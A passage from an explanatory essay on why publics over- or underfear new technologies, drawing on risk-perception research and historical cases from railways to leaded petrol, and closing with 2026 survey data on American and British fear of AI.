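Slovic argued against treating the difference between the public's ranking and the experts' as the public's error, because ordinary people were considering things that a death toll leaves out, such as who bears the risk, whether they agreed to it and whether it threatens future generations. In a town of 1,000 people, a technology that kills one person every year causes the same average number of deaths as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everybody. Someone who fears the second more has not made a mistake in arithmetic, since they may reasonably think that losing the whole town at once is worse than losing the same number of people one by one.

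This defence covers only people who know roughly how many deaths to expect and care about other things as well, so it does not cover someone who thinks that botulism kills more people than lightning, or who is calm about X-rays because they believe X-rays kill hardly anyone. Researchers who ask survey respondents only how risky a technology is cannot tell a difference in values from a mistake about the facts.

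### What averages hide

Most psychometric studies average everyone's ratings before looking for patterns, which makes the patterns look much stronger than they are in any one person. Suppose that a person's ratings of dread and of risk both contain a part that everybody shares, with a variance of 1, and a part peculiar to that person and that scale, with a variance of 3. Across many hazards, the correlation between the person's two sets of ratings is:

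1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25

If 75 people's ratings go into the average, most of the peculiarities cancel out:

1 ÷ (1 + 3/75) ≈ 0.96

A weak tendency in each person has become an almost perfect one in the group.

This happens with real data too. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, surveyed 382 people about 24 activities, including newer worries such as fake news on the internet. The averaged ratings again produced the dread and unfamiliarity factors, but individuals' ratings supported them only modestly. Dread can therefore help predict which technologies a whole public will fear while poorly predicting what a particular railway passenger or pedestrian felt.

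### Liking a technology

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that people who liked a technology tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, while those who disliked it did the opposite. They suggested that people judge both by their overall feeling about the technology, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. In reality, useful technologies are often dangerous, since people are unlikely to tolerate a dangerous one that is useless.

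*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars, pesticides and railways. Half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, because the researchers expected time pressure to make them rely more on feeling. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. That fits the theory, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

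The second experiment was more informative. In Oregon, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each one, and then rated them again. Each student's passages dealt only with risks or only with benefits. The passage on the benefits of nuclear power, for example, described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that did not depend on imported oil, and did not mention safety. If people judged risk and benefit separately, such a passage should not have changed their ratings of risk.

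On average, students who read that a technology had large benefits judged it less risky, and those who read that it had low risk judged it more beneficial. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0. But many students did not respond this way. Only half of the passages changed the rating they were meant to change. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time, and stayed the same the rest of the time.

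Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Their average results were:

| What the passage described | Rating of what it left out | Change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefits | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefits | +0.74 |

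Three of the four results match the affect heuristic's predictions. The exception is the second row, where the judged risk should have gone up. Telling people that a technology is not much use does not seem to frighten them. Praising its usefulness, however, can make it seem safer even when nobody has claimed that it is safe, which may have helped the sellers of radium tonics. The changes were about a point or less, measured a few minutes after people read a paragraph, and the experiments do not show how long they last.

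Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original showed that feelings are the cause, and that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. The results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Fox-Glassman and Weber had one group rate risks and another rate benefits, told each group to ignore the other subject, and found no relationship between the two ratings. When Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey asked the same people about both, they found a very strong inverse relationship. Perhaps people are reluctant to praise something they have just called dangerous.

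### How alarm spreads

Participants in an experiment all read the same paragraph alone, but in ordinary life people learn about dangers from newspapers, officials, campaigners and neighbours, who choose what to pass on. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great public concern. In the first stage, reporters, agencies and interest groups select, repeat and interpret the news of a hazard. In the second, people react by avoiding a product, suing its maker or demanding new laws, and their reactions affect other companies and places and become news themselves.

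Amplification depends partly on what people expect to follow an accident. Slovic argued that a train crash can kill many people without causing much lasting alarm, because the public thinks it understands railways. A small accident at a nuclear reactor causes far more alarm, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but it led to expensive new rules and stronger opposition to reactors across the country.

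The framework is easier to illustrate than to test, since almost any public reaction fits it afterwards. In one of the better attempts, published in 1992, Ortwin Renn and his colleagues compared 128 hazardous events in the United States. Press coverage and public reaction depended more on how many people an event had exposed to danger than on how many it had injured or killed. People who respond this way will be alarmed by a widespread exposure that turns out to be harmless, and may hardly notice when a small group of workers is dying.

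### Dangers that attract little attention

The same processes can reduce concern, which researchers call social attenuation. Roger and Jeanne Kasperson wrote in 1991 about "hidden hazards", serious dangers that a society overlooks or plays down until they have done great harm. They described five kinds:

- Global and elusive hazards, such as acid rain, develop slowly, cross borders and have many causes.
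- Ideological hazards stay hidden because taking them seriously would challenge a widely held belief, such as the right to own a gun.
- Marginal hazards fall on people with little power, such as farm workers who handle pesticides.
- Amplification-driven hazards come from the public reaction itself, which can ruin a town's reputation or its businesses. Ordinary risk assessments leave out this kind of damage.
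- Value-threatening hazards change a society's institutions and way of life faster than people can adapt.

The Kaspersons based this classification on examples and did not measure how often each kind occurs. Their third kind fits much of what happened to people who worked with new materials, whose illnesses seldom became news unless a reporter, doctor or lawyer took an interest.

People in New Jersey reacted strongly to radon, the radioactive gas that radium gives off, when it came from industrial waste, but weakly when it came from the ground. In 1986 the state planned to take soil containing waste from the old radium industry to a quarry in the rural township of Vernon. Thousands of people protested, and the state gave up the plan. Natural radon was already seeping into many houses in northern New Jersey, but Peter Sandman, who studied how people react to risk, noted that homeowners there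 were slow even to test for it. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon in homes causes about 21,000 deaths from lung cancer a year in the United States. Nobody had put the natural gas there, so homeowners had nobody to be angry with, and those who found it would have to pay for the repairs.

Researchers have studied attenuation less than amplification, partly because it is harder to study. A scare leaves headlines, protests and lawsuits to count, while attenuation leaves few traces until somebody measures the harm. Recognising either also requires an independent estimate of the danger. Kasperson and colleagues start from risks that technical experts consider minor. But in 1950 most experts on leaded petrol relied on research paid for by the industry and thought the danger was small. A survey of motorists that year would probably have found little concern, and a psychologist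 who compared it with expert opinion would have wrongly concluded that the public had judged the risk correctly.

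## Which features separated the overfeared from the underfeared technologies

Industry-funded research helped keep motorists calm about leaded petrol. Other cases suggest further reasons why a public might misjudge a technology's danger, such as a death in a crowded street, a competitor with something to sell, or a benefit that customers could feel on the first day. One has to compare the cases to tell which of these reasons matter.

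### What a feature has to do

Some features make a technology more frightening without making anyone wrong about it. If trains with bad brakes kill more people, and passengers are correspondingly more afraid of them, the fear F and the risk R rise together and the error F − R stays the same. A feature predicts error only if it moves fear without moving risk by the same amount, or the reverse:

change in error = change in F − change in R

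Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a machine kills 5 in 100,000 of its users each year, and the users know it. The maker then hides its accident files. Users come to believe that the figure is 1 in 100,000, and because nobody demands a guard on the machine, deaths rise to 8 in 100,000:

(1 − 5) − (8 − 5) = −7

Users now underestimate the danger by 7 in 100,000. Of those 7, 4 come from misplaced calm and 3 from extra danger. A spectacular accident can have the opposite effect, because it both frightens people and prompts repairs.

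### The five cases side by side

The verdicts in the first row of this table are rough. For example, passengers in 1840 had good reason to fear collisions, and people who only wore luminous watches judged the danger of radium about right.

| | Railways | Electric light | Radium | Asbestos | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual verdict | Overfeared | Overfeared | Underfeared | Underfeared | Underfeared after 1926 |
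| Speed and visibility of harm | Sudden, public | Sudden, public | Years later, hidden | Decades later, hidden | Sudden in factories, slow in the street |
| Personal benefit to users | Fast, cheap travel | Bright light without a flame | Glowing dials, hope of health | Protection from fire | Smoother engine |
| First victims | Mostly workers | Mostly linemen | Dial painters, patients | Miners, factory workers | Factory workers |
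| Makers' control of the evidence | Weak | Weak | Strong until about 1925 | Strong for decades | Strong for about forty years |
| Rival who publicised the danger | Promoters of other lines | Edison | None | None | One, silenced in 1936 |
| Exposure chosen? | By passengers | Not by pedestrians | By customers; painters misled | Seldom | Not by people in the street |
| Resemblance to a known danger | Coach crashes | Lightning | X-ray burns, familiar mainly to specialists | Other dusty trades | Lead poisoning |

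Personal benefit does not explain the difference, because people in all five cases got something they valued, or thought they did. Nor does the identity of the first victims, since most of them were workers in every case. Whether people had chosen the risk does not explain it either, because railway passengers should then have been calm and insulation workers alarmed. Resemblance to a known danger also fails as an explanation, because lead was one of the oldest known industrial poisons and motorists still burned leaded petrol.

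The three remaining features are how quickly and visibly the harm appeared, who controlled the evidence, and whether a rival publicised the danger. All three match the verdicts on which technologies were overfeared and which were underfeared, provided leaded petrol is classified by its effects in the street.

With only five cases, a useless feature can line up by luck. If one tossed a coin to decide whether each technology had a given feature, 2 of the 32 possible results would separate the overfeared pair from the other three perfectly. The chance that at least one of seven useless features would do so is:

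1 − (30/32)^7 ≈ 36%

The chance of three perfect matches would be much lower, at less than 1%, if the three features were independent, but they are not. A company can hide a cancer that appears after thirty years far more easily than a lineman's death in front of thousands of people, and a rival has little to publicise until somebody is visibly hurt.

### Three technologies that fit the simplest rule

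The simplest hypothesis is that people fear sudden, visible harm too much and slow, hidden harm too little. Because this hypothesis came from the five cases, testing it requires other evidence.

Shoe-fitting X-ray machines fit the rule. From the 1920s to the 1950s, a child buying shoes could put both feet into a wooden cabinet and see the bones inside the new shoes. According to ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, a museum page from an American research organisation, only a millimetre of aluminium separated the feet from the X-ray tube. About 10,000 machines were in use in the United States in the early 1950s. A 20-second look gave the feet 7 to 14 roentgens. The 1946 American standard allowed 2 roentgens in a five-second exposure, and more than 60% of the machines inspectors tested exceeded it. The machines were advertised to parents as a way to guard their children's foot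 health.

Nobody reported an injury to a customer from the shoe-fitting fluoroscope, but a saleswoman who had used one 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed dermatitis on her hands, and a shoe model was burned so badly that she lost her leg. The case that customers feared the machine too little rests on the dose. The highest dose to the pelvis was about 170 millirem per viewing, so a dozen viewings in a year would have equaled about six or seven years of natural background radiation. The extra cancer risk to any one child was small, but at least one survey found that shoe salesmen regarded the machine as a sales gimmick, so families were accepting the risk for almost no benefit.

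Cigarettes became a mass habit early in the twentieth century, and the lung cancer epidemic followed about 25 years later, according to *This is not a pipe*, a short review of the history. Nobody polled the first generation of smokers, but Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018) collected later polls in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*. In January 1954, 82% of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, and 39% believed that it did. By June, 90% had heard this, but the share who believed it was still 39%. Belief reached 50% in 1957, fluctuated for several years, and was 62% in March 1964, two months after the Surgeon General's report on smoking.

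Behaviour changed even more slowly. Blizzard reports in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* that the share of Americans who had smoked in the past week stayed between 40% and 45% from 1944 to 1972. Richard Doll, who had studied the Rochdale asbestos workers, later found that smoking kills about half of those who never quit.

Cigarette makers had worked to keep the public unsure whether smoking caused lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* recounts that they set up a research committee to insist that the link was unproven, and announced it in an advertisement in 448 newspapers. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the companies were still calling the dangers unproven in 1999. The polls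 cannot show how much this campaign limited belief in the link, because Gallup first asked about the cause of lung cancer in the same month the advertisement appeared.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the third case. Thomas Midgley, who had found tetraethyl lead, helped develop them in 1928 as a coolant for refrigerators. The older coolants were poisonous and had killed people in their homes. To show that the new gas was safe, Midgley breathed in a lungful and blew out a candle with it. He was right that it was safe in the kitchen. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The first users had therefore underestimated the risk, but no one in 1935 could have known about it. Many Americans took the warning seriously, and sales of spray cans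 fell before the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

### Four that do not fit

Motor cars killed people as suddenly and publicly as trains did. In the United States they killed more than 12,000 people in 1920 and more than 30,000 in 1930, when an American's annual chance of dying that way was about 1 in 4,000, roughly 75 times a New Yorker's risk from electricity in 1888. In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati petitioned for every car to be fitted with a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour, but the motor trade campaigned against it and voters rejected it. By 1929 Americans owned some 23 million cars. Someone who buys a car may know the danger well, so this case is better evidence of acceptance than of underfear. The rule still predicts that people would fear cars too much, and there is little sign that they did.

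One would expect the public to have feared nuclear power too little, because radiation is invisible and the cancers it causes take years to appear. For most of its first two decades the American public did seem fairly relaxed about it, and in the mid-1970s more people favoured building reactors than opposed it. Fear grew towards the end of that period and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Whether people then feared nuclear power too much depends on the measure. They did if one compares reactors with coal, but the League of Women Voters members who ranked nuclear power riskiest also expected it to cause the fewest deaths.

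Genetically modified food, first sold in 1994, alarmed much of Europe even though any harm from eating it would probably be slow and hard to trace. In Britain, a clearly labelled modified tomato purée sold well in two supermarket chains from 1996 until a public alarm in 1998 and 1999. European governments suspended approvals of new modified crops until 2004, while Americans ate modified maize and soya with little protest.

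Experts have not entirely agreed on the risk of genetically modified crops. Before the American National Academies published a reassuring review in 2016, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* cited evidence that some of these crops threatened human health, other species and food security. The agency's report also covered weedkillers and effects on wildlife, so the Academies' review is a better guide to the danger of eating the crops.

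Microwave ovens small enough for a kitchen counter reached American shops in 1967. Microwaves can burn people, but they cannot break the bonds in DNA as X-rays can, and a switch cuts the power when someone opens the door. After tests found that some ovens leaked, the government set a strict limit on leakage in 1971. In 1973 the magazine *Consumer Reports* still declined to recommend any microwave oven. Ownership nevertheless rose from about 1% of American households in 1971 to about 25% in 1986. The public's fear was probably excessive, but no good poll shows how many people felt it.

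Mobile phones allow a better test, because people in many countries were first exposed to the same invisible waves at about the same time. Burgess (2004), in *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution*, found that Finns used phones more than anyone else but hardly worried about them. Italians also used phones a great deal, but they worried about "electrosmog", and their government set the world's strictest limits on it. British newspapers had been printing alarming stories since 1996, yet 42 million of the country's 58 million people owned a phone by late 2001. In Australia, parents chained themselves to the fences around phone masts, although a phone held to the ear normally gives its user a much stronger dose than a mast down the road. The physical risk can hardly have differed much between Finland and Italy, so something other than the nature of the harm must explain why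 Italians were more afraid.

The rule gets three of the seven test cases right, about as many as guessing would. The seven are not a random sample, so this score is weak evidence of how well the rule works for technologies in general, but it does show that the rule has large exceptions.

### Whether benefit, dread or trust repairs the rule

One could add a second condition to deal with the exceptions. This table shows how three candidates perform:

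| Exception | Personal benefit | Dread | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cars | Helps: drivers gained a great deal | Helps: most crashes killed few people | Unclear |
| Nuclear power | Helps: the electricity was no different | Helps: people thought of the bomb | Helps from the 1970s |
| Modified food | Helps: mostly farmers gained | Unclear | Helps in Europe |
| Microwave ovens | Fails: owners gained every day | Helps: people associated them with radiation | Unclear |

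Some independent evidence supports the role of personal benefit. The British tomato purée was cheaper by weight than the ordinary kind, and shoppers bought modified food when it saved them money. In The Conversation's interview *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, the Harvard scholar Calestous Juma said that early fears of cancer from mobile phones faded in Africa as people saw how useful phones were. Experiments on the affect heuristic found that praising a technology's benefits makes it seem somewhat safer.

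Radium tonics did their buyers no good. They fit the rule that people accept technologies that benefit them only if perceived benefits count, and the main evidence that customers thought the tonic Radithor was beneficial is that they bought it. Applied this way, the rule is circular, because it uses people's acceptance of the tonic to explain that acceptance.

Dread best explains the fear of nuclear power. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities twelve years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, so the public associated nuclear energy with destruction before it feared reactors. In other cases dread is hard to tell apart from the fear it should explain, because psychologists measured it by asking people who had already made up their minds. Dread is also hard to apply to cigarettes. Duch and his colleagues cite a 1947 poll in which 59% of Americans named cancer as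 the disease they would dread most, and no more than 10% named any other single disease. People can dread cancer and still smoke if they do not believe that cigarettes cause it.

Trust could explain why people feared some technologies too little and others too much. Parents trusted the magazine that commended the shoe machine, and motorists trusted the Surgeon General's committee. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. Modified soya reached British shops later that year. Trust was damaged before the alarm over modified food began, which is consistent with distrust causing the alarm, but shoppers kept buying the tomato purée for two more years. Nobody seems to have measured how much people trusted car makers in 1910 or oven makers in 1970, and inferring distrust from the public's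 alarm would assume that distrust caused it.

### Juma: the people who stand to lose

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Juma surveyed 600 years of disputes over new technologies and concluded that people resist them because they expect to lose income, identity, power or a way of seeing the world, often regardless of the actual danger. On this view, arguments about health and safety often conceal economic worries.

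Some of Juma's cases closely resemble the quarrels over tunnels and wires. Mechanical refrigeration alarmed the ice industry in the nineteenth century and, as TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies* notes, set off a debate about whether refrigerated food was safe. American margarine makers faced special taxes and labelling laws that Juma says were meant to keep margarine off the market.

A technology that threatens people's identity can frighten them as much as one that threatens their money. In the 1890s a few doctors warned that cycling would give women "bicycle face", a permanently strained expression, though much of the medical press was sceptical. The doctors who gave this warning seem to have worried more about women's new freedom to travel than about the condition itself.

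In the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016), Juma adds that resistance grows when a few people get the benefits while many bear the risks, and when the risks come before the benefits. The reverse order would help to explain why people were calm about radium, asbestos, leaded petrol, cigarettes and CFCs, which all pleased their users at once and did most of their harm later.

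People can resist a technology without fearing it. Juma writes that Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years because it would have weakened religious leaders, and presumably none of them thought a printed book would injure its reader. His book collects cases of resistance, so it cannot show how often people with something to lose failed to raise an alarm. Sellers of benzol had good reason to attack leaded petrol, but it made little difference. People with a selfish motive can also be right, as Edison was about the danger of high voltage.

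### Fressoz: dangers that people knew about

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *The Lessons of Disasters* (2011) that earlier societies understood how uncertain the outcomes of new technologies were and knowingly went ahead. He cites the physician Marcus Herz, who wanted to halt smallpox vaccination until doctors had watched its effects over at least two generations. Opponents of gas lighting in Paris said that an exploding gas tank could demolish the city. In Marseille, neighbours brought hundreds of lawsuits over acid fumes from soda factories.

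He calls the process that let them do so "disinhibition". In *Modernity and the Climate Crisis* (2024), an extract from his book *Happy Apocalypse*, he argues that safety standards, permits and health surveys generally legitimised what companies had already done.

Shoe-fitting machines are a good example from outside his period. Their manufacturers asked a body of industrial hygienists for a uniform safety standard, received one in 1950, and could then advertise that their machines met it. The 1926 report on leaded petrol helped the Ethyl company in much the same way, whether or not it was meant to.

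Other safety rules made people safer. Railway signals reduced collisions, and wiring codes made electric light less dangerous. Fressoz's general account doesn't establish whether a particular rule lowered the risk or only the fear, so anyone applying his idea has to check each rule separately.

Fressoz's argument also depends on who knew of the dangers. The sociologist Barthe complained in *Aux risques du passé* (2012) that Fressoz was vague about who had made dangers acceptable. Fressoz replied that he had named them, including the chemical manufacturers and the Paris health council, which rewrote the pollution rules in their own interest. His reply answers the complaint about the powerful, but it doesn't show what ordinary users knew. Dial painters and the first refrigerator owners, for example, did not knowingly accept a danger.

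People could also be alert to danger in general and still judge particular dangers badly. Eugène Huzar, a lawyer whom Fressoz rediscovered, warned in 1855 that gases from factories and steamboats might disturb the climate within a century or two, but he also wondered whether digging up coal would tilt the Earth's axis.

### Visible harm is easier to fix

A third explanation needs no difference in fear at all. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that two technologies each kill 100 people in their first year, and that the public believes each kills 60. Everyone can see how the first one kills, so engineers cut the deaths to 10 a year. Nobody notices the second, which spreads until it kills 1,000:

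| | Public's early estimate | Deaths in the first year | Deaths twenty years later | Verdict from the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | 60 | 100 | 10 | Overfeared by 50 |
| Hidden harm | 60 | 100 | 1,000 | Underfeared by 940 |

The public began by underestimating both dangers equally. A historian who compares early fear with later risk will find opposite errors.

By William Farr's estimate, the risk to British railway passengers fell fivefold in a generation. Visible injuries helped turn Americans against X-ray viewing machines. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, describes several incidents that eroded public trust, including one in which a California shipyard's first-aid machine mutilated 57 workers between 1941 and 1943. By 1970, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA reviews history of 'shoe-fitting fluoroscope'*, 33 states had banned the shoe-shop version and the other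 17 had restricted it.

This explanation probably covers part of the pattern, especially for railways. It cannot explain why some doctors expected tunnel air to spread scarlet fever, since that danger never existed and so could not have been fixed. It also does not explain why people came to fear nuclear power more than coal.

### What so few cases can show

This comparison covers only twelve technologies, or thirteen with mobile phones, included because people remember that the public misjudged them. It leaves out technologies that the public judged about right, which may have had the same features. If sudden harm is just as common among those technologies, it does not predict overfear.

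Hindsight also affects how we classify a technology. In November 1924 anyone would have classed leaded petrol as a sudden and visible killer, because five men had just died of it within days, and the rule would have predicted too much fear. We class it as slow because we now know what it did to children, and that same knowledge is why we say people underfeared it.

In such comparisons, slow poisons also look more underfeared as research continues. The European Environment Agency points out that researchers kept finding new harms from asbestos, lead and tobacco, often at lower doses than before. Each discovery raises R and makes the early public look more foolish, although its beliefs have not changed.

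Nobody seems to have run a fairer test, which would rate a set of technologies on these features in their first few years, before anyone knew how they would turn out, and compare the resulting predictions with the evidence decades later.

### Ranking the features

Of the features considered here, control of the evidence about risk has the strongest support. It can reduce fear while the risk remains or grows, and company files show that people did this deliberately. Slow, hidden harm has the next strongest support, but more exceptions. Natural radon in houses suggests that such harm can lead people to fear a risk too little even without a manufacturer's influence.

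| Rank | Feature | What it seems to predict | Best support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers control the evidence | Underfear | Files on radium, asbestos, lead and tobacco | Nuclear power's American promoters were also its regulators until 1975 |
| 2 | Harm is slow and hidden | Underfear that lasts | Three main cases, cigarettes, radon | Nuclear power, modified food |
| 3 | A rival publicises the danger | Alarm, justified or not | Railway tunnels, Edison, refrigeration | Benzol sellers had little effect |
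| 4 | People trust those who vouch for it | Calm, justified or not | Leaded petrol, British beef | Historians often infer it from the outcome |
| 5 | It resembles a dreaded danger | Overfear | Nuclear power and the bomb | Lead, cigarettes |
| 6 | Users benefit personally | Calm | Experiments, tomato purée | All five main technologies had it |
| 7 | People choose the exposure | Calm | Phones and masts | Asbestos and lead |
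| 8 | Workers are the first victims | Nothing these cases can show | None | True of nearly every case |

The order of the middle rows is a judgment that one good study could change. Who was harmed first may still matter, even though it is in the last row. If nearly every new technology injures workers first, and workers' illnesses seldom become news, warnings will come late for all of these technologies, and comparing them will not reveal the cause.

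## What surveys show about public fear of AI

Pollsters were already asking Americans about artificial intelligence in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, whereas nobody polled the first buyers of radium tonics or leaded petrol. Pollsters have recorded the fear of AI in detail, but the size of the largest risks is still unknown.

### Concern against excitement

Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report the answers of 3,488 American adults in June 2026 beside those from earlier years:

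| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Almost the whole rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Since then AI has become far more capable, but the national figure has hardly moved. Concern rose among adults under 30 and fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026 among those aged 50 to 64. The question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, though, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

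Other pollsters get different numbers by offering different answers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls that used random samples. This table shows the 2026 results from the same five organisations, using Quinnipiac's newer September poll and Annenberg's spring one:

| Pollster | Question | Negative | Neither, both or unsure | Positive |
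|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | More harm than good? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg | Effect on the United States over ten years? | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life? | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| Ipsos | Good or bad for society? | 57% | 1% | 42% |

When people can choose a middle answer, many do, and very few give an enthusiastic one. Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, by ratios ranging from less than 1.5 to 1 to nearly 6 to 1.

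The trend also depends on the question asked. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose back to 39%. Gallup's results through 2025, taken alone, would have suggested that the public was becoming less worried.

Roser left out polls of people who sign themselves up to answer surveys, because such polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's random sample. YouGov's respondents sign themselves up, so its polls are more useful for tracking one question over time than for estimating exactly how many people hold a view.

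Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea, although the same models are on sale in all three countries. Italians also worried more than Finns about mobile phones, so a country's general tendency to worry may also affect how its people see AI.

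### Jobs, fake news and children

People almost everywhere worry that AI will eliminate jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that pessimism about work prevailed across a 37-country survey. In the United States, McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while only 5% expect more.

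People are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs overall. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, reported by TechSpot, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. The two beliefs are compatible, so the difference is not necessarily wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would still keep theirs.

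King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that six in ten people in Britain think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, and that one in five expect it to cause civil unrest.

False information may worry Britons even more. When the ONS (2026), Britain's national statistics office, asked adults in June about AI's negative effects, 81% mentioned difficulty telling whether news is fake. The use of personal data without consent came next, at 77%, then cybercrime, at 63%.

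The evidence on children is more limited. A YouGov survey in March 2026 found that 79% of Americans were concerned about the effect of technology on children's development, but the question covered all technology, including phones and social media. A second report from King's College London (2026) found that British parents were much more likely to be worried than excited about AI.

### How many people fear extinction?

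Depending on the question, between a quarter and three quarters of Americans seem to fear that AI could wipe out humanity:

| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First for *Politico*, September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
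| *The Argument*, May–June | Extinction from AI is likely | About 25% |

The first question measures concern, which depends on both how likely people think a disaster is and how much it would upset them. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% may be very concerned because everyone's life is at stake, while someone who thinks it is 20% may be unconcerned. The 73% therefore cannot be used to estimate F, the chance people believe they face.

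The other questions come closer, although none required a numerical answer. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Public First poll of 2,064 adults, in which 17% called the danger "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". In the October poll, fewer people rated extinction a high risk than any of the other dangers. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) lists those as hacking (73%), the elimination of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%).

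Few people seem to vote based on their views about AI. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters and found that only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues, far fewer than the share who thought it was likely to cause extinction. Perhaps many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely hold the belief loosely, or can't think of anything a politician could do about it.

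### After the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of advanced AI, and a researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned of human extinction. One might expect these statements to have changed public opinion sharply.

Answers to the broadest question changed little after the warnings. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, put the figure at 53%. Two polls of about 1,400 people can easily differ by four points by chance, so the warnings may have had a small effect in either direction, but a large one would have shown.

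The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast also shows no clear jump. It was 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026) and 64% in an October poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Different organisations ran the two polls, so the fall probably means little, but most Americans held this view before the September warnings.

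Fear that AI will end the human race has risen among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans polled from 18 to 21 September called AI's risks very serious.

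Much of this division existed before the warnings. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence was still 46%. Democrats and Republicans live with the same AI, so new evidence about its dangers is unlikely to explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions. The change of president is a more likely explanation, especially as Donald Trump has promoted AI and called warnings about it a hoax.

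In the Public First poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders were sincere when they said the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can distrust an executive in general and still believe him when he says his own product is dangerous, because sellers don't usually say that.

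To isolate the effect of the warnings, a pollster would have had to ask similar samples the same extinction question in August and October. Pew's reports from that autumn can't show this effect because Pew had finished interviewing in June.

### Slow down or stop?

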